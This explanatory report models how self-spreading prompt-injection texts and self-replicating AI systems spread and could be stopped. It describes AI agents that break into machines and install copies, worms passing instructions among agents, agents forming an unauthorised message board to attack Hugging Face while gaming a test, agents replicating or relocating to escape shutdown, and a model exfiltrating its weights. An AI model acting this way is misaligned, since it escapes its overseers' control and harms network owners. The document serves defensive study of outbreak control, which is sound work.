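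There are hardly any data on how agents are connected outside Moltbook, and nobody seems to have published a degree distribution for agents inside companies, agents that exchange files, or commercial multi-agent software. Moltbook's active population peaked near 124,000 agents a week and then fell by more than a factor of ten, so the measurements from February describe a much busier forum than today's.

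### Experiments with self-spreading texts

The best-known early experiments date from 2024. Stav Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a text that spread between simulated e-mail assistants. These assistants stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, Morris II never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped spreading once the assistant no longer drew on the stored message. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, used an image that simulated agents passed on in conversation.

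In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested unmodified OpenClaw agents on a closed network. They ran 2,250 trials with five language models, giving an infected agent up to three attempts to infect another in each trial. A trial counted as a success only if the infecting text survived a restart, triggered a harmful action and spread onwards. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant. In 90 further tests, the infection could spread along a chain of up to five steps. The average chain length was between 3.0 and 4.8 steps, depending on the route. Chains were shortest when the language model had to reproduce the text itself, because the wording drifted.

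No agent recovered without help. In each of another 90 trials, the text was still there after five restarts. One of OpenClaw's settings, a sandbox that discards changes to the agent's files, prevented infection completely, but none of the 50 real configurations that Zhang and colleagues found online used it. Restricting which commands an agent may run blocked the harmful action but not the spread, so an agent could look healthy and still infect others.

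*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 agents and one planted infected file. The agents could not message one another, but their users exchanged ordinary files. The study ran every setting twice with each of four models. It also ran each model in three larger settings with 30 agents and three infected files.

| Model | Agents infected, small groups | Chance that a chain continues at each step | Agents infected, groups of 30 |
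|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 0.71 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 0.84 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 0.93 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 0.98 | 90–100% |

In the small groups, an agent counted as infected if its memory retained the attacker's goal. Fewer agents, between 32% and 73%, also remembered enough to pass it on. In the groups of 30, agents that were infected early each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. The number of infected agents grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, because agents rarely came across infected files. When they did read one, they usually became infected.

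Hubs mattered in these groups, but less than the published figures suggest. Of the infected agents, 53% infected no one, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Some of this inequality is unavoidable. If three files infect a whole group of 30, the average agent infects only about 0.9 others, so chance alone would leave about 41% of agents infecting no one, and the top 20% would cause just over half of the transmissions. But the three largest spreaders were the most widely read agents in their runs, as one would expect of hubs.

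The researchers argue that resetting an agent's memory would not end an outbreak, because the agent could catch the infection again from a file. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, and 22 of the 30 infections traced back to it. Unlike a virus on a forgotten USB stick, a file that people keep opening keeps spreading the infection, and it does not recover on its own.

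Several things limit what these results imply for real agents. The main experiments depended on an outside server that the attacker had to keep online. The texts were also expensive to develop for the more resistant models. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a text that spread reliably among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, and they stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. Small simulations may also exaggerate the danger. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes tests on an imitation of Moltbook with only a few agents, where the researchers believed an idea could spread much more easily than on the real forum.

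The largest gap is the lack of data on recovery. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) presents an epidemic model whose threshold depends partly on how many others an agent hands work to and how quickly infected agents recover or are contained. Its experiments measured how often an agent carried out a harmful action after exposure, but not the full chance of infection or the recovery rate. Without a recovery rate, nobody can calculate the spreading rate λ for real agents.

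There are signs of such texts outside these experiments, but no documented epidemic. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 Moltbook posts within 72 hours that contained planted instructions for AI readers. It also cites an OpenAI report that self-copying instructions emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, but they had no effect outside the simulation.

### AgentWorm's projection

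Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They chose the SIS model and assumed that every agent has contact with five others in each cycle of interaction. With Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, an infected agent infects 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle, so the number of infected agents triples at first. In continuous time this is growth at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, the recovery rate is −ln 0.95, or 0.051. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the reproduction number, the average number of agents that one agent infects before someone cleans it:

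ln(1 + 5 × 0.40)/(−ln 0.95) ≈ 21.

The reproduction number is 32 for the least resistant model, which has a success rate of 84%. The share of agents infected settles at one minus the inverse of the reproduction number, which is 95% for the first model and 97% for the second. If operators clean 50% per cycle, the reproduction number falls to between 1.6 and 2.4, and 37–58% of agents stay infected.

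The formula used by Zhang and colleagues implies that frequent enough cleaning can end an infection by itself, although they conclude that it cannot prevent a network-wide outbreak. If s is the success rate, the infection dies out once operators clean more than 5s/(1 + 5s) of the infected agents per cycle. That threshold is 67% for the most resistant model and 81% for the least resistant. With one contact per cycle instead of five, the projected infection dies out at a cleaning rate of 50%. The difficulty of meeting these targets depends on how long a cycle lasts, and the cleaning rates in the projection are assumed, not measured.

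The success rates could be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real chats are busier and people may notice suspicious requests. But the success rate s excludes agents that passed the text on without carrying out the harmful action. With Kimi-K2.5, the text spread onwards in 55% of trials, while the projection used 40%.

This projection has no hubs, since every agent has five contacts. Adding hubs would change little at these infection rates, which are well above the epidemic threshold for a homogeneous network. On a Barabási–Albert network with the same average degree, the mean-field equations give 40–55% infected instead of 37–58% when operators clean half the infected agents per cycle, and 94–96% instead of 95–97% when they clean 5%.

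Hubs would matter if operators cleaned much faster. If they cleaned 90% of infected agents each cycle, the infection would die out on the homogeneous network but persist in roughly 2–10% of agents on a Barabási–Albert network of 40,000. Hubs would also let defenders end the infection by protecting fewer agents. With 50% cleaning, they would have to protect 37–58% of agents permanently on the homogeneous network. On the Barabási–Albert network, the mean-field formula gives a figure of 8–19% if they could protect the best-connected agents first, but in simulations this method required about twice as many nodes as the formula predicted.

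### Recruitment through a message board

In July 2026, agents joined a real attack without any self-copying text. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The agents set up a message board inside OpenAI's systems, shared their discoveries, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

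Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat the incident as recruitment, in which a population grows because agents that are already running join it. This growth stops when no agents are left to recruit, and in this incident only the agents in the test could be recruited.

The fact that 700 agents took part is not enough to show contagion. All of them were taking the same kind of test, so many may have had the same reason to attack, regardless of what the others wrote. To tell the two causes apart, one would need to know what each agent had read before it joined.

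The board linked agents that should have had no links. If all 1,200 read everything on it, each could influence 1,199 others, and the homogeneous threshold would be about 0.0008. Wang and Saxena calculate that one compromised agent can start an outbreak through a channel with only ten readers, even if they all use the model that best resisted planted instructions in a published test. For that to happen, each reader's chance of catching the infection only has to be slightly above one in ten.

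### Hubs that have an owner

A message board is a hub, and its owner can remove every link through it at once by shutting it down, without knowing which agents are infected. But the owner does need to know that the board exists and that something is spreading on it. OpenAI controlled the systems on which its agents had built their board, but it had not authorised the board. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

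Moltbook's operator is in a stronger position because every post passes through its servers. It can delete infected posts or filter new ones without closing the forum. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data, one topic group contained 65% of all comments, so filtering that group alone would cover most of the discussion. People who run many agents are hubs of another kind. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents. That is an average of 88 each, so one person can clean dozens of agents at once by resetting all of theirs.

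The attacker may also own a hub. In the main file-sharing experiments, infected agents had to contact the attacker's server to spread the infection reliably. If defenders block that server, agents have to reproduce the text from memory, which is less reliable.

Switching off a hub cuts links, but the text remains in agents' saved notes and in files that people have already copied. It can spread again when the hub reopens. Agents with accounts on several messaging services also stay connected when one service closes.

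A model provider can do more, because it can stop the agents themselves by refusing to run the model for them. This would also stop every healthy agent that uses the model, unless the provider can tell which ones are infected. No single provider could have stopped the whole outbreak in Zhang and colleagues' projection if the agents used all five models, which come from different developers. A provider also cannot stop an agent that runs a downloaded model on somebody else's computer.

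## How well can AI systems copy themselves onto other machines?

In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken into other computers, installed a language model there and started working copies, and some copies have gone on to do the same. Because these copies run on captured machines, no model provider can switch them off. But the researchers chose targets that were easy to break into, told the systems to replicate and did not try to stop them. The tests show that replication is possible but give little idea of how fast a replicating AI would spread on real networks.

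### The steps of a copy

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets in training. A working copy needs these weights, a machine with enough memory to run them, and a harness (the ordinary software through which the model runs commands). To copy itself, the AI system has to rent or break into such a machine, install the weights and harness, and start the copy. The number of copies can keep growing only if each copy can repeat the process.

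Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the weights of Claude and GPT models are secret, so a system built on one of those models would first have to steal the weights from its developer. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the price of renting a suitable graphics processor at $1–2 an hour, so renting one all year would cost a copy roughly $9,000 to $17,500. They tested theft instead, by having their agents break into a machine.

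RepliBench, a set of tests that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers the steps of replication separately: obtaining resources, getting weights out, installing them on new machines and staying there. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is lenient, because a system that succeeds in 7% of single attempts meets it. If replication took four tasks in a row, each with that success rate, only about one attempt in 40,000 would get through them all.

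The Institute later reported that measured capability had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate in its evaluations. Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI tracked it as a condition for releasing models, but Air and colleagues note that neither company still does so.

### Copying onto an open machine

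Early tests of the whole sequence gave the AI system free access to the place where the copy would run. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes tests at Fudan University in Shanghai of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers gave each model a harness and told it to copy itself. Llama succeeded in 50% of ten trials and Qwen in 90%, according to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*.

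An online critique, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, describes statistical gaps in the test. Each model had only ten trials, so the true success rates could plausibly be from 24% to 76% for Llama and from 60% to 98% for Qwen, and the test does not establish which model is better at copying itself.

The Fudan group then extended the test to 32 systems, and 11 copied themselves, as Pan, Dai and colleagues report in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Some used models with only 14 billion weights, which can run on a personal computer.

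Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. They gave agents based on 21 models control of a cluster of machines and ran each agent ten times in each of two situations. In the first, requests were piling up and the agent had to restore normal service. Two more copies were enough to do this. Claude Sonnet 4 started two every time, while Qwen2.5 72B started 66 over the ten trials. In the second, an automatic process was shutting copies down. Claude Sonnet 4 started more copies than necessary in nine of the ten trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved its service out of the process's reach in seven.

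Zhang, Yu and colleagues conclude that over half the agents have a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That seems too strong. Adding copies of a busy service is routine administration, and in the shutdown test the instructions made continuous availability the agent's "primary mission". The commercial models also ran on outside servers, so a new copy contained no weights, and the provider could have stopped it. Little evidence supports the claim that a threat of shutdown can override a ban on using more resources. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the agent replicated in three of ten trials with the threat and two of ten without it.

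### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research made the agent break in before it could copy anything. The agent and its target ran in separate isolated containers. The target was a web application with a single planted flaw and no defences. In the prompt, the researchers identified the target and told the agent to get in, find login details and install a copy. They counted a run as a success if the installed model answered requests.

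| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

For most models, installing the copy was harder than breaking into the target machine. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the target every time but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced 29. OpenAI's models improved too, with the success rate rising from zero for GPT-5 to a third of runs for GPT-5.4.

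The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore applies only to the first generation of copying, because the copies would be Qwen models and would succeed at Qwen's rate.

The percentages also leave out refusals, which were common. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a copy in only 7% of all runs. Leaving out refusals is reasonable if someone releases the system on purpose, because that person can fine-tune an open-weight model to stop refusing.

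To test whether copies could keep copying themselves, Air and colleagues restarted the test from machines that an agent had set up, with a new target and a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If each copy had only one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would succeed against all three.

In a separate demonstration on rented machines, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from Canada to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. It had to find and exploit a different flaw each time, but the researchers had stored the address of the next machine on each one.

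Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the tiny Slammer worm needed about 12 seconds, including the search for a target. To copy itself, Qwen3.5-122B has to transfer about 119 gigabytes of weights or download them from a public site. Some agents, most often Opus 4.6, chose to download the weights without being prompted.

### A worm that shares graphics processors

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested how a worm that uses an AI model spreads through a whole network. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. Each machine had at least one weakness common in real companies, such as an old unpatched flaw or a default password. The worm used an open-weight model from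 2025 that runs on a single graphics processor. The researchers ran the test fifteen times, for seven days each time, and the worm started each run on one attacking machine with no knowledge of the network.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and had copies running on 20.4 of them (62% of the network). Guan and colleagues give 73.8% rather than 70%, but their figure seems to be a share of the weaknesses identified. The longest line of descent in a run averaged about five generations of copies and never exceeded seven.

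Single attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded only 44% of the time. Most failures occurred because the model chose the right approach but wrote faulty code. The worm made up for these failures by sharing stolen passwords among its copies, and when one copy failed against a machine, another tried a different approach.

Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time, using ready-made tools from the researchers. They supplied these tools because the model had kept making errors when it tried to install the software itself. The model still had to deal with whatever went wrong.

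Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics processor able to run the model. A copy on any other machine can carry out commands but cannot run the model that chooses them. It sends each request for reasoning to an infected machine with a suitable processor, and switches to another if that one is overloaded or gone. These requests form a second network alongside the one through which the worm spreads, and in it a few machines run the model for all the others.

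If defenders disable all the machines that run the model, including any outside the company, the worm's remaining copies can do nothing new. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of infected machines would not neutralise the worm, but that cannot be true of every subset.

In the main runs, the worm did not have to capture machines that could run its model. The researchers supplied all reasoning from a shared pool, which no defender could remove, so that they could run several networks at once with 30 graphics processors. The 20.4 machines therefore carried agent software but not their own copies of the model. In a separate test with real graphics processors attached, the worm installed and started the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues accept that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would have if it had begun with only one machine able to run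 the model.

The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model was trained. On three additional machines with such flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts after reading published security advisories. Patching one flaw can stop an ordinary worm that depends on it, but this worm could look for another way in.

The number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially as in the simple epidemic models, and slowed as the easy targets ran out. The difference may come from the small size of the network or from limits on how quickly the AI model could answer requests, but 33 machines are too few to tell.

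### Cheap devices instead of servers

Servers with large graphics processors are uncommon and usually have an administrator. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic published on 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether smaller models could spread across poorly protected household devices instead. They estimate that such replicators would take days to double in number, and that small models may be only months away from being able to do this.

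The parts were tested separately. A model with 9 billion weights set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. A model with 26 billion weights ran on fifteen Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, but at only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 43 minutes for a thousand tokens.

Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), so losing one box would stop the model until another replaced it. Infections with the Mozi worm last about two days on average. If each box also kept its part of the model for about two days, one of the fifteen would drop out roughly every three hours. In that time the group would produce about 4,500 tokens, or a few pages of text.

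The spreading test used eight simulated Android devices with a control port that required no password. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and ran on a separate server, while the installed model has 8 billion. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

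Therefore, no model that fits on the devices can yet manage the whole process. Zhou and Freeman extrapolate that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices.

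### Why real networks may be harder

The researchers themselves raise the most serious objections. Every machine in the Toronto network was vulnerable, whereas a real network mixes a few weak machines with many secure ones. Air and colleagues add that their web applications stored login details for the underlying machine, which real ones rarely do. Their agents also never had to search for a server to copy themselves to, and the team thinks the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding one that has a suitable graphics processor, is reachable from the internet and has a flaw the model can exploit.

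No defender took part in either study. The Toronto network had no antivirus software, active firewall or other defensive software. In a real company, a transfer of 119 gigabytes or a sudden load on a graphics processor might attract attention, although both are routine where people work with AI models. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, long enough for hundreds of replications at their measured speed. That figure predates these worms, and a worm that scans and copies itself constantly may be easier to notice than a careful human intruder. But a criminal would include features that help the worm hide, which the Toronto team deliberately left out.

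BGR raised a different objection to the first Fudan study, that the models were only following orders. This objection is relevant to whether an AI system might start to replicate on its own. Evidence that one would is limited to special conditions. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The objection does not apply to deliberate release, because a criminal can order a model to replicate.

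In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, the journalist Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Kimwolf, a conventional network of hijacked devices, has infected more than two million machines, mostly Android TV boxes. This supports that view, but it also suggests that there are many weakly protected devices, which removes one of the doubts about whether a small replicator could find targets.

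### The missing rates

How fast an AI system spreads depends on how often it finds suitable machines, as well as on its success rate in the laboratory. Suppose a copy attempts one suitable machine an hour and succeeds a third of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B did. It then produces eight new copies a day and has to survive for only three hours on average to replace itself. If only one machine in a thousand is suitable and the copy spends an hour on each machine, it produces one new copy every 125 days. A quick scan would rule out many unsuitable machines, so the real rate probably lies somewhere between these two, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

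The rate at which copies are lost is also unknown. Nobody cleaned any machines during the Toronto runs, so the recovery rate was zero and the spreading rate λ has no finite value. Tests with defenders who find and remove copies would give a first estimate, but calculating a real λ also requires knowing how many machines are vulnerable, how many of them can run the model, and how long a copy lasts on each.

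The nearest available figures come from ordinary malware. When internet providers quarantined customers whose devices had Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If infections are cleaned at a steady rate, they last about five and a half days on average with quarantine and ten days without notification. A replicating AI that doubled every three days in the absence of cleaning would grow at either cleaning rate, while one that doubled every eight days would shrink at either. Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "days" is consistent with both doubling times.

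## Could a replicating AI be driven extinct?

Defenders could probably stop every running copy of a replicating AI that depends on a provider or on a small number of powerful machines. Stopping every running copy would be much harder if the AI ran on neglected devices all over the world. If the developer has published the model, destroying every stored copy is close to impossible. The 2001 result does not settle the question, because some differences between a replicating AI and the infection in that model make extinction easier and others make it harder.

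A pessimist could argue that a replicating AI would persist however slowly it spread, because the internet has large hubs and infections on such networks have almost no epidemic threshold.

This argument relies on the well-known hubs on maps of routers and network operators, but malware does not spread along those links. A replicating AI that scans for targets is closer to White's simplest case, in which any machine can infect any other. That case has an ordinary threshold, so the copies die out unless each makes at least one more, on average, before someone removes it.

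Hubs matter if the system spreads through contact lists or shared passwords. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) mentions a worm that researchers at the security firm Calif built with the help of AI models. It could take over a WeChat account and send itself to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking anything. The 2001 theory fits such a worm fairly well, although the company that runs the app can fix the flaw for all users.

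Even on a network with hubs, six assumptions of the 2001 model are doubtful for a replicating AI.

| Assumption | Replicating AI | The difference favours |
|---|---|---|
| Every node can host the infection | Few machines can run a capable model | Extinction |
| All nodes recover at the same rate | Some owners clean within a day, others never | Persistence |
| Recovered nodes are open to reinfection at once | Patches protect machines for a while | Extinction, but only weakly |
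| Links are fixed | The system can pick new targets | Either |
| The infection does not adapt | The system can try another way in | Persistence |
| Defenders treat all nodes alike | They can go after the important machines first | Extinction |

### Machines that can run a copy

If only a random fraction h of machines can run the AI model, an infected machine can spread the AI along only a fraction h of its links, on average. This has the same effect as random immunisation and raises the mean-field threshold from λc to λc/h. On a Barabási–Albert network of a million nodes with an average degree of 6, the threshold is 0.048 if every machine can run the model and 0.48 if one in ten can.

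If only one machine in a hundred is suitable, the system runs out of machines it can spread to. A machine at the end of a random link has about 21 links, and on average only 0.2 of them lead to another suitable machine. Most chains of copies then end within a step or two, however fast the system spreads along each link. The shortage is less severe if the suitable machines are also the best connected.

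A worm can get around this limit as Guan and colleagues designed theirs to, by having a few machines run the model for all the others. But if ten machines serve a thousand, defenders only have to find those ten before the worm captures more.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that computing power is a "leash" on AI swarms. A conventional botnet, a network of hijacked devices, costs its owner very little to run, whereas a swarm needs a model and processors. Guan and colleagues conclude the opposite from their worm, because it steals its computing power and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But suitable processors are still scarce, and the worm has to share them with their owners. Computing power will limit swarms less if small models that run on household devices become capable enough to replicate, which Zhou and Freeman expect within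 months.

### How copies disappear

The SIS model gives every node the same recovery rate, and using an average rate can greatly underestimate how long infections last. Suppose half of all owners clean an infected machine after one day on average and the other half after 100 days. Infections then last 50.5 days on average, but the average cleaning rate is 0.505 per day, which implies a duration of only about two days. If a copy makes a new one every ten days, each copy makes about five others on average, while the average cleaning rate implies that it makes only 0.2 and that the population dies out.

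In this example, the outcome depends mainly on the machines that people neglect. If defenders help the careful owners to clean their machines instantly, almost nothing changes, because each copy still makes five others. If defenders get the careless owners to clean theirs within ten days, each copy makes only 0.55 others and the population shrinks.

The SIS model also assumes that nodes recover independently, which is why an infection's survival time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. But if an event that removes all copies at once has a 10% chance of happening each year, the population survives for at most about ten years on average, whether it has a thousand copies or a billion. If a system runs through one provider, the provider could cause such an event by deciding to stop serving it. There is no obvious equivalent for copies of an open-weight model on many kinds of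 machine.

Patches make a cleaned machine immune for a while, until someone discovers a new flaw or the owner reinstalls old software. On a homogeneous network, let R be the number of others that one copy infects when all machines are vulnerable, D the average length of an infection and M the average length of immunity. The steady prevalence is

ρ = (1 − 1/R)/(1 + M/D).

With R = 2, infections that last a week and no immunity, half of the machines are infected. If immunity lasts a year, 0.9% are. Temporary immunity makes the infection rare but doesn't end it, because the threshold is still R = 1. In a small network the infection could die out by chance, most likely in the lull after the first wave, when most machines have just become immune.

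### New targets and new methods

Fixed links help an infection on a network with γ above 3, because a hub's neighbours can keep reinfecting it. A system that constantly picks new targets loses some of this advantage, and the 2001 formula then describes its spread better. But it can also go around a broken link and use a list of stolen passwords to return to a cleaned machine. Whether switching targets helps the system overall depends on how easily it finds new ones.

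The ability to adapt favours persistence. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of methods, and Guan and colleagues write that patching the flaws it exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. But hundreds of thousands of machines still had Conficker years after Microsoft released a patch. Patches also help only people who install them. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited a flaw for which a patch had existed for months, and NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage.

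A worm that can reason may find another flaw in a patched machine, so the patch may only lower λ for that machine rather than make it immune. Guan and colleagues' worm could also use newly published security advisories, which makes the time between announcing a flaw and installing the patch more dangerous.

A worm's ability to adapt is also limited, because all copies of a model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. A trap that catches one copy would probably catch many. Guan and colleagues suggest using a version of their worm to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. They also recommend better detection and dividing networks into isolated parts, which would slow any worm, however it breaks in.

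Finally, defenders can immunise hubs first, which works well in the models. The hubs of a replicating AI would include the machines that run the model for others and the cloud companies that rent out processors. Many of these have owners who could act quickly, but the owners may not notice. Crawley and Tanaka point to criminals who secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and suggest that misaligned agents could steal processing power in the same way.

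### A critical population size

All these models assume that each infected machine spreads the infection independently of the others. AI agents could work together. Crawley and Tanaka's model, published in October 2026, describes what might happen if a larger population were better at breaking into machines. The population is made up of units, which are active AI systems that can help add more units. A new unit may be a fresh copy or an existing agent that joins.

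Consider first units that work alone. Each makes one attempt to add units in every interval of length τ, and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ units on average. A fraction μ of the units disappears in each interval because somebody shuts them down or they lose access to their computing power. The number of units, N, then changes as

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. With μ = 0.2 and κ = 2, this threshold is 0.1. At the threshold, ten units make ten attempts, one succeeds and adds two units, and two others disappear, so the population stays the same size. The starting number doesn't affect whether the population grows, because gains and losses are both proportional to N. This is an ordinary threshold, much like the one for White's simplest case.

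Now let all N units work on one shared attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κ units for every existing unit. The equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each further level of the tree multiplies the number of paths, and so the work, by B. They assume that each small increase in depth solves a constant fraction of the cases that would still fail, so the chance of failure falls as e^(−ρd), where d is the depth and ρ here measures how much depth helps. With an amount of work C, the units can search to a depth of about ln C/ln B. The chance of failure therefore falls as C^(−ρ/ln B). If the units share the work perfectly, C is proportional to N, and

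1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), with β = ρ/ln B.

Here p_ref is the success rate that someone has measured in a test with N_ref units. The population neither grows nor shrinks when p(N) equals μ/κ, which gives the critical size

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In the worked case, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, β is 0.035 and μ/κ is 0.2. Each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4%, which is enough to produce a critical size of about 463. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink, but a population of 500 of the same agents could grow without limit. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

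With κ fixed at 2 and the same p_ref and β, the formula gives these critical sizes:

| Share of units lost per interval (μ) | Success rate needed (μ/κ) | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 463 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 21,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.7 million |

Faster removal raises the critical size enormously. Because better agents lower it, Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to re-estimate it for each new generation of models.

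On a large scale-free network, where there is no epidemic threshold, even a weak infection can grow back after defenders have nearly wiped it out, especially if a hub is still infected. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, by contrast, defenders only need to bring the population below the critical size, and after that it keeps shrinking. With μ = 0.4, a population of 1,000 grows by about 4% per interval. If defenders cut it to 100, it shrinks by about 9% per interval at first, then faster as it gets smaller, and is down to a single unit after roughly 23 intervals.

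Cutting communication would work just as well in the model. If defenders split 1,000 units into ten groups of 100 that cannot reach one another, every group would be below the critical size without any units being removed. Closing a shared message board could therefore drive the agents extinct rather than only slow them down.

But a smaller population might not collapse. In the formula, success depends only on the current number of units, so the survivors immediately lose the benefit of cooperation. Real survivors would keep the stolen passwords and working break-in methods that the larger group had found, and could use them to grow again.

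The equation also describes an average, which can differ greatly from the typical outcome when all units depend on one shared attempt. Take μ = 0.4, κ = 2 and a success rate of 20%. In four intervals out of five, the population falls to 0.6 times its size, and in the fifth it grows to 2.6 times. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become huge. A typical population shrinks by about 20% per interval and would need a success rate of about 35% to avoid shrinking. With the other numbers unchanged, that higher rate raises the critical size from 463 to about 160,000.

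The evidence for β is also thin. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to results that OpenAI published for 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a test of writing working attacks against known flaws, the fitted values ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, which would put the critical size between about 90 and 1,800. Each fit uses only three data points, and the test did not involve adding new agents. Crawley and Tanaka present the fits only as a check that the data are consistent with the model.

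They also explore less favourable forms of cooperation. If the useful work grows only as N^0.72, the critical size rises from 463 to 1,714. If large groups get in each other's way, the population may grow only between two limits, 761 and 2,610 in their example, and would level off at the upper limit if it started between them. Larger populations may also be easier to detect. In the worked case, success doubles as the population grows from 16 to 463, so if the loss rate doubled too, the population would still be shrinking at 463.

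Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories enlarge groups of agents gradually in controlled environments and measure how their hacking ability changes, though they do not claim that any existing population is near a critical size. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, but its published results for security-related tasks cover only groups of up to 16 agents.

### Three kinds of extinction

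In an epidemic model, a virus is extinct when no node is infected. Similarly, an AI could be called extinct when no copy is running. But someone can restart it from stored weights, just as a virus can spread again from a forgotten USB stick. Even if all the files are gone, people may still be able to train a similar model. "Extinct" could therefore mean that no copy is running, that no weights survive, or that nobody can bring the system back.

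| What defenders have to eliminate | If only the developer has the weights | If the developer has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Running copies | The developer and its cloud providers can stop them | Somebody has to find and clean every machine |
| Stored weights | The developer can delete its own files | Everyone who has downloaded the model has to delete it |
| The ability to start again | The developer can restore a backup or train the model again | Anyone with the files and a suitable machine can do it |

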